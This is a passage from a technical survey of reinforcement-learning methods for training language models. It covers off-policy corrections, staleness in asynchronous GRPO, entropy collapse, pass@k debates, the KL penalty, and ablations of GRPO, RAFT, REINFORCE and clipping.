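Without a correction, adding 1 to both rewards reverses the update, so it favors the worse token. With capped weights, the update favors the better token, but adding 1 still changes it.

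In their October 2026 analysis, Han and Hu propose estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted score, instead of the average of their product. Adding a constant to the reward does not change this covariance. Without truncation, the covariance equals the usual importance-weighted gradient.

One can compute a covariance by centering either variable, so subtracting the mean reward should be enough. Han and Hu show that this holds for response-level weights, where the group mean removes the problem completely. It fails for token-level weights. The average weighted score then differs from one prefix to the next, so its sum differs between responses and can be correlated with reward. If $\bar s(h_t)$ is the average at prefix $h_t$, the group-mean estimate contains an extra term,

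$$\text{Cov}_\mu\Big(R,\ \sum_t\bar s(h_t)\Big)$$

They recommend subtracting $\bar s(h_t)$ from each token's weighted score, with or without a group mean. They also expect the best constant baseline to be above the mean reward, since long responses have larger scores and tend to receive higher rewards. In runs where wrong answers are longer than right ones, the same formula would give a baseline below the mean.

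### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin had introduced this subtraction shortly before as score centering. They split the expected update at a prefix into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\text{Cov}_\mu(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Here $s$ is the token's score and $\bar s$ is its average under the generator. The drift depends only on the average reward, and when that is positive, it trains the model to imitate the generator, including its errors. The generator then copies the trainer's new weights and makes the same kind of error relative to them, so the target moves away again and the errors accumulate.

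Group centering does not stop this drift. Advantages average zero over the whole group, but their average is positive after a good first step and negative after a mistake. The policy therefore drifts toward the generator after a good first step and away from it after a mistake.

Computing $\bar s$ exactly requires the generator's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. Storing these for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens would take 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens and fill in the rest from the trainer's own distribution, which changed training time by less than 1 percent.

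Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base while lowering the numerical precision of the generator. With an 8-bit generator, training was stable for 800 steps without any correction and reached 58 percent training accuracy. When the attention cache was stored in 4 bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52 percent and token-level truncation reached 51. With even lower-precision integer formats, score centering reached 30 percent, truncation 12, and every other method less than 5. So score centering had a clear advantage only when the mismatch was severe. They made it severe on purpose, as a substitute for much longer training with a mild mismatch. In separate tests with noise added to a small model's weights, DPPO collapsed at every noise level.

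Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, using either an 8-bit generator or one that kept its original weights for all 40 updates. Test accuracy was 8.2 percent before training and 46.5 percent after training on fresh data:

| Correction | 8-bit generator | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Token-level truncation | 43.2% | 20.9% |
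| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both truncation and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Centering alone fully corrected for rounding error but not for old weights. It removes the drift but still measures the covariance under the generator's distribution, so it gives −0.16 instead of −0.25 in the two-token example. Li and colleagues found that the rounding error stayed about the same size throughout training, while the gap caused by old weights grew with every update. Any bias left by the correction enters the next update and can widen the gap further.

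PPO failed with old weights because these runs measured its ratios against the policy just before each batch, which left out the whole gap between the trainer and the generator. PPO did not fail in a similar test by Marek and Ryabinin, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the reference policy.

### A lower baseline as pessimism

The pull toward the data can also be useful. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that, for a broad class of updates, there are only two ways to train on another policy's data and leave the best policy unchanged. One is to use full response-level weights, and the other is to use a KL penalty with a baseline equal to the best achievable penalized reward.

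The second way works because, under the best policy, every response has the same penalized reward. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta=1$. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Their penalized rewards are $1-\ln(0.73/0.5)$ and $0-\ln(0.27/0.5)$, both about 0.62. Subtracting the group mean leaves each with an advantage of zero, whichever policy generated the data.

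Lowering that baseline by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to every advantage. On fresh data, this would not change the average gradient. On a fixed dataset, it adds $\delta$ times the gradient of supervised training on the collected responses. This makes the policy less likely to move toward responses that the data barely covers, where the reward estimate may be too high. Researchers who train on fixed datasets call this pessimism.

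Cao and colleagues prove that, with the shift, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. Their guarantee would otherwise require data that covers every policy under consideration. The proof depends on the KL penalty and on deterministic transitions, so it does not apply to agents whose tools return random results. They did not test the result in experiments.

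This pull toward the data is what Marek and Ryabinin call drift. It can help or hurt, depending on whether the data source stays fixed. In their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, training on fixed data was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0, which never penalize a response. When the data came from a slightly perturbed generator that kept copying the trainer's weights, those rewards were the least stable and group-centered rewards the most stable. A lowered baseline could therefore be risky in online training.

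### How much staleness training can tolerate

For GRPO without corrections, the answer depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics and varied how often the generator received new weights. Both sizes gave the same results:

| Updates between synchronizations | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
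|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Stable |
| 32 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Updates before collapse | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Stability depended on the product of the synchronization interval and the learning rate, which measures roughly how far the policy can move between synchronizations. In longer runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, the limit on this product was between $2.56\times10^{-6}$ and $3.2\times10^{-6}$. Extrapolated to a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, that limit would allow only two or three updates per synchronization, though Song and colleagues tested no interval below eight.

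A lower learning rate can also delay a collapse without preventing it. With 16 updates between synchronizations, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$ postponed the collapse from update 32 to update 160, and reward could improve in the meantime. The time to collapse appears to be exactly the same for every interval, but the experimenters dated each collapse to a synchronization, so with an interval of 32 they could not distinguish a collapse at update 5 from one at update 30. Qwen3-8B, with an interval of 16, lasted twice as long as the Llama models at each learning rate that led to collapse.

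Staleness can slow learning even when training doesn't collapse. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Qwen3-8B improved more slowly over the first 400 steps when the trainer accepted older responses. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that the mismatch between the two programs grows with staleness and that fixed clipping limits become unreliable. It proposes tighter limits for the stalest tokens.

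With corrections, some methods have worked with data up to 64 updates old. The method in *COPC* (2026) uses a value network and corrects both the weight of each token and its advantage, since an advantage computed for an old policy also goes out of date. Its gains persisted at a staleness of 64 steps, and it ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO. Marek and Ryabinin tested staleness by updating the generator every 64 steps, and the best method in their test combined score centering with truncated or masked weights.

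A fixed limit on the age of the data does not account for how far the policy has moved. Li and colleagues instead synchronize the generator when the effective sample size of the token ratios falls below half the batch. In their runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size under truncated importance sampling fell below that threshold at update 11, the same point at which training began to diverge from on-policy training. Synchronizing at that point prevented collapses that clipping and centering alone did not. On the smaller model, their full method scored 31.7 percent with old weights, about the same as truncation with centering and well below the 46.5 percent from fresh data.

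## Exploration and the pull of the starting model

An agent with random weights has to find a reward by chance before it can learn, so algorithms for games and robots add randomness. Some make the agent take a random action now and then, and others add an entropy bonus to the reward. A language model usually explores without either, by answering the same prompt several times. Yang and colleagues point out that appending a token is deterministic, so all the randomness in an episode comes from the model's choice of tokens.

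This works because pretraining has already steered sampling toward sensible text. If a task has a single right answer of ten tokens, a policy that picks uniformly from 100,000 tokens would find it once in $10^{50}$ attempts. A pretrained model might find it once in a thousand, which is often enough to find by sampling.

### How often sampling finds a right answer

If the model solves a task with probability $p$, a group of $K$ independent answers contains at least one success with probability

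$$1-(1-p)^K$$

| Success rate $p$ | 16 answers | 64 answers | 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 2.5% |

At $p=0.001$ and $K=16$, the trainer would have to visit the prompt about 63 times, on average, to get the first success. Larger groups don't produce more successes on average if the total number of answers is fixed. 1,024 answers to such prompts yield about one success on average, whether they are split into 64 groups of 16 or four groups of 256.

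On a task that the model never solves, every group has equal rewards and contributes no gradient. A baseline from other prompts would not help, because it would give every wrong answer the same negative advantage. The resulting updates would average to zero and only add noise. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the examples that most need new reasoning patterns also provide no learning signal.

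Progress on these tasks has to come from elsewhere, such as training on easier problems. All prompts share the same weights, so this training can raise the success rate on harder problems too. If that rate rises from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, a group of 16 samples becomes almost a hundred times as likely to contain a success. This is the reason to use a curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty.

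Another option is to change the prompt. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called GOLF. When a group's average reward is very low, GOLF shows the model its own failed attempts with written critiques, asks for revisions, and replaces one failed answer in the group with a successful revision. On five chat and writing benchmarks, GOLF averaged 50.2 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 40.9 for the best alternative, and 69.3 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 67.1. The model still finds the better answer by sampling, but it relies on critiques from a separate model with 235 billion parameters.

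### Why entropy falls during training

Exploration by sampling lasts only as long as the samples differ. The usual measure of this is the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$\mathcal H=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a),$$

which is 0 when one token is certain, 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens, and 11.5 for a uniform choice among 100,000.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. They used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Accuracy $R$ followed the entropy closely:

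$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. A fit to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. The formula also implies that accuracy has a ceiling of $b-a$, reached when entropy is zero. A model whose entropy has fallen from 0.7 to 0.1 has made about 90 percent of the improvement the formula allows.

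Cui and colleagues also explain the fall. For a small policy-gradient step of size $\eta$, the entropy at one position changes by about

$$\Delta\mathcal H\approx-\eta\;\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and the only other token 0.1, and the reward is 1 for the right token and 0 for the wrong one. The entropy falls by $0.036\,\eta$ if the likely token is right and rises by the same amount if the unlikely token is right. A good starting model's likely tokens are usually right, so its entropy mostly falls. This fits their finding that the covariance is larger on easy prompts than on hard ones.

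They describe the relation as the model trading entropy for reward. The fit alone doesn't establish this, because any two quantities that change fast at first and slowly later will follow some smooth curve. Accuracy can also lower entropy directly. Huang and colleagues, whose distribution-matching analysis explained how noise reduces entropy, split the entropy of whole responses by outcome:

$$\mathcal H=h(p)+p\,\mathcal H_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,\mathcal H_{\text{wrong}}$$

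Here $h(p)$ is the entropy of success versus failure, which is at most 0.69. In their measurements, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of right ones. Suppose wrong answers have an entropy of 60 and right ones 20. Raising the success rate from 30 to 70 percent then lowers the total entropy from 48.6 to 32.6, even if the right answers stay as varied as before.

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026), Yu, Li and Wu tested whether entropy predicts accuracy across training methods. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods, and the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. GTPO reduced entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0 percent of the MATH500 problems, compared with 77.2 percent for the best method. They ran each method with only one seed, so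 small differences in rank mean little, but GTPO's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model stops being useful when it has almost no entropy left. However, every trained model they could assess used a narrower range of correct solution strategies than its starting model.

### Entropy bonuses and large vocabularies

Cui and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, the entropy bonus used to train game-playing agents, at four strengths. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. At 0.005 entropy held steady, but the model did no better than the other versions.

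Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, explains why a bonus that works in games can fail here. The bonus speeds up optimization but shifts the optimum toward randomness. In Shen's bound on the lost reward, if $m$ of the $|\mathcal V|$ possible actions are acceptable at every step, a bonus of strength $\lambda$ adds a bias of

$$\lambda\,T\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal V|}{m}$$

over $T$ steps. With 5 acceptable actions out of 10, the logarithm is 0.69. With 5 acceptable tokens out of 100,000, it is 9.9, about 14 times larger. In a simulated task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when there were five or fewer.

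The entropy bonus also rewards the wrong kind of variety. An even choice between two sensible tokens adds only 0.69 nats of entropy, while spreading probability over the whole vocabulary can add more than ten times as much. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training with a plain bonus left the distribution of the first token nearly uniform, with many meaningless tokens among the most likely. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a plain bonus often led to incoherent text.

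Long answers make this worse. If the bonus puts 0.1 percent of the probability on senseless tokens at each position, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them, and a 10,000-token answer has a 0.005 percent chance. *TRE* (2026) argues that one bad token often ruins the rest of an answer, whereas an agent in a grid world can usually step back. This may be too pessimistic for models that check their own work, but even they use tokens to fix their mistakes.

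Several newer methods therefore encourage variety only where it is likely to help. Shen computes entropy over only the most likely tokens and adjusts the strength of the bonus during training. Clip-Higher changes the clipping limit, and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) finds that this preserves updates that raise entropy.

Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens with the highest covariance. The top 0.02 percent had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method drops some of these tokens from the update, and their KL-Cov method penalizes changes to the tokens' probabilities. On seven mathematics benchmarks with a 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 45.8 percent, Clip-Higher 47.2, Clip-Cov 50.3 and KL-Cov 52.2. Yet they found no relationship between the entropy level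 they maintained and the model's performance.

At 7 billion parameters in the later test by Yu and colleagues, KL-Cov had the best average but Clip-Cov failed. Clip-Cov's MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps, as the model's answers hit the length limit. Training can also fail when entropy is high. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that rising entropy consistently accompanied reward collapses, and that suppressing the updates that raised entropy made training more stable.

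### Does training add abilities or concentrate them?

If a model learns only from its own successes, reinforcement learning may just make it repeat what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem, its expected value is $1-(1-p)^k$, as above.

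A model can get much better at pass@1 and much worse at pass@256. Take two problems with these success rates:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell.

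With so many attempts, the base model could reach some correct answers by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it answered correctly less than 5 percent of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. That helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Training on a stronger model's answers raised pass@k at every k measured.

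They concluded that the base model bounds what the trained model can do. In the literal sense, every possible answer is "already in the base model," because a language model gives each one some probability above zero. Raising a success rate from one in a million to one in ten would then count as concentration, even though users would gain a new ability. The claim is informative only if it is limited to what the base model can do in a realistic number of attempts.

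The replies look at individual problems instead of averages. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. As training went on, a noticeable fraction became solvable, but the model could no longer solve a growing number of other problems. Pass@256 shows only the net result, so it can fall while the model learns to solve new problems.

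Some of these gains may be chance. A model that solves a problem 0.2 percent of the time fails all 256 attempts 60 percent of the time, and would then have a 40 percent chance of solving it in the next 256 without any training. The paper's second experiment avoids this difficulty. When the model was trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. The model may still have had some chance of solving those problems, since a model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time fails all eight attempts about two times out of three. The experiment therefore shows that training on rarely solved problems can increase the range of problems a model solves, but not that training can work on problems the model has no chance of solving.

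Two other papers from 2026 report similar findings. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that training mostly improves performance on easy problems. Learning hard problems can expand what the model solves, but it also makes the model forget easy ones. The model forgets little on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, so pass@k can rise there. In domains it has trained on too much, heavy forgetting hides the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a method to preserve the model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from preserving this ability, though the evidence covers only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

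In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) argue that training only concentrates existing abilities. Over 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They take the second rise as proof that the knowledge was already there. The starting value of 94.5 percent supports them, but the rise does not, because pure concentration would not be expected to increase pass@256. Their better evidence is that simple classifiers using the model's activations detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at every checkpoint.

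*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also examined a model's internals and reached the opposite conclusion. It identified 13 features that had no measurable role in reasoning at the first few checkpoints but a clear one by the end, and described them as built from scratch. A feature that the base model had but rarely used might show the same pattern, so neither study settles the question.

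The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' view that training usually makes occasional successes frequent and loses some rare ones. But training also brings some problems within reach, mostly those where the model already has a small chance of success or can build on what it learns from easier ones, so the evidence does not support a fixed limit on what the model can learn to solve.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

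The KL penalty to the reference model holds the model near its starting point, because training can destroy abilities that pretraining provided. Such a penalty would not help a robot controller that starts with random weights, because its starting behavior is not worth preserving.

This penalty is different from PPO's trust region, which can also use a KL divergence. The GRPO objective contains both a clipped ratio to the latest policy and a KL penalty to the reference model.

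| | PPO's trust region | KL penalty to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the policy with | The policy that generated the batch | A frozen copy of the starting model |
| After each round | Moves along with the policy | Stays where it was |
| Purpose | Keeps the batch a fair guide for the update | Preserves what the starting model does well |
| Limits total drift | No | Yes |

A token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.5 over 22 batches without exceeding PPO's clipping limit in any of them, but the KL penalty depends on the total change from the starting model. By the end, the penalty subtracts $\beta\ln 50$, or about $3.9\,\beta$, from the reward each time the model samples that token.

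The strength $\beta$ determines how far the reward can pull the model. The policy with the highest penalized reward is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model solves a task 0.1 percent of the time, the success rate would rise to 0.27 percent at $\beta=1$, 2.7 percent at $\beta=0.3$ and 96 percent at $\beta=0.1$. The relative probabilities of the right answers stay the same, so in theory the penalty also preserves variety among them.

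RLHF practitioners kept the penalty for moving away from the reference model mainly because a learned reward model can mistakenly give strange text high scores. The penalty keeps the policy close to text for which the scores are reliable.

A sound checker is just as accurate on unfamiliar text, so the main argument for the penalty does not apply when rewards are verifiable. The penalty still holds back large improvements and requires keeping a frozen copy of the model in memory. Yue and colleagues, following DAPO and Dr. GRPO, removed it to avoid constraining learning.

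Ablations consistently show that the penalty can limit reward, but their results conflict on whether it preserves variety. When Cui and colleagues added it, entropy stabilized but accuracy got worse. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty with $\beta=0.001$ left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The formula predicts the opposite, and a penalty this weak should hardly matter at the optimum, so the drop is probably due to how training proceeds, or to chance.

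Huang and colleagues tested several penalty strengths while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH problems with GRPO. A strong penalty severely limited the reward. After 20 passes through the training set, models trained without a penalty were more accurate on problems similar to the training set, but their pass@k collapsed on much harder sets such as Apex 2025. Testing only on familiar problems would therefore miss this drawback of dropping the penalty.

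They also tried a conditional KL penalty, which applies only to right answers and subtracts their average log-ratio. If three right answers have log-ratios of 2, 1 and 0 to the reference model, the ordinary penalty uses those values directly, so it penalizes the whole increase, including the part that comes from being right more often. The conditional version uses 1, 0 and −1, so it discourages the model from favoring one right answer over another without holding down the overall success rate. At a strength that preserved about as much variety among right answers as an ordinary penalty of 0.3, it reached higher accuracy throughout training. It also did better on the harder problems than ordinary penalties of similar strength, though all of these runs used a single small model.

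## Removing the parts one by one on tasks with checkable answers

When a program checks the answers, flaws in a learned reward model can't distort a comparison between training methods. Since 2025, several groups have trained models on mathematics with GRPO or PPO, removing one part of the algorithm at a time. Their models all trained well without a value network. The groups disagree about clipping, dividing by the standard deviation, and how much a model learns from wrong answers. Many of these disagreements come from how they set up their experiments.

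### What wrong answers contribute

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how far a model can get by imitating its own right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a collection of about 860,000 problems, with four answers per prompt and at most 4,096 tokens per answer. Their version of REINFORCE used rewards of +1 and −1 directly, with PPO's ratios and clipping but no baseline. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

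| Method | What it trains on | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Right answers | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Right answers, with ratios and clipping | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | All answers | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Answers to prompts with mixed results | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | All answers, relative to the group | 56.3% | 28.4% |
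| PPO | All answers, with a value network | 52.5% | 26.9% |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models without training on wrong answers. It learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed as its entropy fell. Raising the upper clipping limit to 1.28 kept the Llama model's entropy higher and improved its later results. In these runs, wrong answers seem to have helped mainly by keeping the policy varied.

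REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ even though it used more information. When all four answers to a prompt are wrong, each gets a reward of −1, so the update pushes against whichever wrong answers happened to come up. Reinforce-Rej skips prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. Ignoring clipping and length, its expected update on a prompt with success rate $p$ and $K$ answers is

$$\big(2-p^{K-1}-(1-p)^{K-1}\big)\,\nabla p,$$

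compared with $2\nabla p$ for REINFORCE. The direction is the same, but very easy and very hard prompts get less weight. At a success rate of 1 percent, 96 percent of groups of four are all wrong, and together they supply only 49 percent of the expected update. Skipping them removes most of the noise and about half of the signal.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong. One of their ablations on Llama doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group mean also gives those answers an advantage of zero, but it did not improve REINFORCE's reward. GRPO differs from that version only in also dividing by the standard deviation, which hardly helped Reinforce-Rej. Part of GRPO's lead therefore remains unexplained.

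All-wrong groups can also be useful. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary perfect answer to each group when computing advantages, so that the answers in an all-wrong group get negative advantages instead of zero. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including these groups improved pass@k averaged over different values of $k$. The average rose from 30.5 to 31.3 on AIME 2025 and from 84.4 to 86.1 on the easier AMC contest. This result is compatible with that of Xiong and colleagues, who measured success on single attempts. Pushing probability away from wrong answers may help a model find a solution in many attempts without making one attempt much more reliable.

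Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, make a stronger claim, that negative feedback is indispensable. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 grade-school problems from GSM8K, with eight answers per prompt and at most 512 tokens per answer. They updated only a small set of added weights, about 10 percent of the model's size. RGRA, their own method, is GRPO without ratios and clipping. The scores are averages over five English-language benchmarks:

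| Method | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8% | 32.8% | 17.2% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| RGRA | 26.5% | 38.3% | 20.2% |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| RAFT | 8.7% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 22.6% | 30.9% | 19.0% |

(The paper gives 13.4 percent for the untrained Llama model, but the five scores it lists average 17.2.)

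Removing negative advantages caused a collapse only in the smallest model, whose answers shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps. The other two models lost 1.6 and 0.3 points. The format reward may explain the collapse better than the lack of negative feedback does. An answer earned 1 point for being right and 0.1 for following the required format. If all eight answers are wrong and only one follows the format, GRPO gives that one an advantage of about 2.6, as much as it would give the only right answer in a group. RAFT also picks it as the best of the eight. Full GRPO makes well-formatted wrong answers less likely again whenever the group contains a right one, but RAFT and positive-only GRPO never do. Xiong and colleagues used no format reward, and their RAFT runs did not collapse in this way.

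The last row of the table also counts against the stronger claim. The rewards in that row were never negative, so REINFORCE had no negative feedback either, yet it still improved the smallest model. However, it made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse than before training, which is good evidence for using a baseline.

### Clipping and the number of updates

RGRA scored slightly higher than GRPO on all three models, and Carrino and colleagues conclude that clipping is unnecessary. Across all 27 model-benchmark pairs, RGRA scored higher on 17, lower on 9 and the same on 1. If the 26 untied comparisons were coin flips, RGRA would win at least 17 of them about one time in twelve. More importantly, the paper's list of settings omits both the clipping limit and the number of updates per batch. If the trainer took only one update per batch, clipping never took effect, and removing it could not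 have changed the results.

Clipping improved results in Xiong and colleagues' runs, which took at least two updates per batch. RAFT++, which uses both probability ratios and clipping, did best, followed by plain RAFT, which uses neither, and then RAFT with ratios but no clipping. They point out that this contradicts Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that clipping happens so rarely that it can be left out. Their explanation is that the few ratios far from 1 can seriously harm training.

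The ratio in PPO's objective weights each token's gradient and determines when to drop it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* separates these two functions. With the ratio clipped at 0.8 and 1.2, removing the weights but keeping the clipping gave nearly the same results as GRPO. REINFORCE, which has no clipping, collapsed. Both sets of experiments suggest that the benefit comes from dropping tokens whose probabilities have changed too much, and that the weights can do more harm than good without clipping.

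*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* most directly tests how much the number of updates matters, by comparing 2 and 16 updates per batch. It starts from a conflict between two earlier methods. One trains only on the most uncertain fifth of tokens, and the other, AR-Lopti, reduces the influence of unlikely tokens. Unlikely tokens tend to be chosen where the model is uncertain, so the two methods are nearly opposite, yet gains were reported for both. The first used 16 updates per batch and the second used 2.

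The paper's own method sets a separate clipping limit for each of five groups of tokens, sorted by probability. If a token's logit changes by a small amount $\Delta$, its log-probability changes by about $(1-\pi)\Delta$, where $\pi$ is its probability. The variance of the ratio should therefore be proportional to $(1-\pi)^2$, and a fit to training data gave an exponent of 1.90, close to the predicted 2. The clipping range for group $b$ is

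$$\epsilon_b=0.2+3\,\sigma_b,$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the group's ratios. If that is 0.1 for rare tokens and 0.01 for common ones, the ranges are 0.5 and 0.23. The method is called ACPO, for adaptive clip policy optimization, and has no connection with the earlier ACPO that limits the product of ratio and advantage.

The table shows accuracy on the Countdown puzzle for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter one:

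| Method | Countdown, 2 updates | Countdown, 16 updates | Mathematics, 2 updates | Mathematics, 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 73.3% | 74.4% | 38.7% | 36.0% |
| CISPO | 74.3% | 55.1% | 37.9% | 35.5% |
| Most uncertain tokens only | 70.6% | 73.8% | 35.4% | 35.0% |
| AR-Lopti | 65.8% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 26.5% |
| Adaptive clipping | 75.7% | 76.3% | 39.9% | 38.7% |

The number of updates explains part of the conflict. When it rose to 16, AR-Lopti lost 7 to 8 points, while training on uncertain tokens lost almost no points in mathematics and gained 3 on Countdown. But neither method beat DAPO on these tasks, even with the number of updates that was supposed to suit it.

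CISPO, which caps the weight of a token's gradient but never drops the token, lost 19 points on Countdown. The paper takes this as a sign that CISPO is unstable when it reuses data heavily, but the evidence comes mostly from that one task. In the other three settings (mathematics, and questions about tables at two model sizes), CISPO lost an average of 1.7 points and DAPO lost 1.9.

Clipping can also change the direction of an update. When the trainer split a batch into several clipped steps, the resulting update pointed about 47 degrees away from the gradient of one combined step, though the two were similar in size. An ablation with one update per batch would not show this effect.

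### Normalization and wasted prompts

Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *GPG*, removed nearly everything from GRPO. Their method, group policy gradient, has no critic, reference model, KL penalty, ratio or clipping. It multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by the reward minus the group mean. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the MATH dataset and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks:

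| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 43.7% |
| GPG | 43.9% |
| GPG, divided by the group's standard deviation | 45.3% |
| GPG, rescaled for groups with equal rewards | 47.8% |
| GPG, rescaled, with extra sampling | 48.3% |

The bare method matches GRPO, which is the clearest result in the table. The rescaling corrects for groups whose answers all get the same reward, since these contribute no gradient. If $M$ of the $B$ examples in a batch belong to such groups, averaging over the whole batch makes the gradient smaller, so GPG multiplies it by $B/(B-M)$. This factor was between 1.5 and 4 during training. The last version also keeps collecting answers until at least 60 percent of the batch contributes a gradient.

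The gain from rescaling is uncertain because it comes mostly from a few problems. Compared with the bare method, the rescaled version solved two more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and four more of the 40 in AMC 2023, and these six account for 87 percent of the improvement in the average. A constant factor would also make little difference with an optimizer like Adam, which adjusts for the typical size of the gradients, so any benefit must come mostly from changes in the factor between batches. GPG also beat GRPO on several image tasks, including geometry questions, where it scored 50.8 percent and GRPO scored 47.5 percent.

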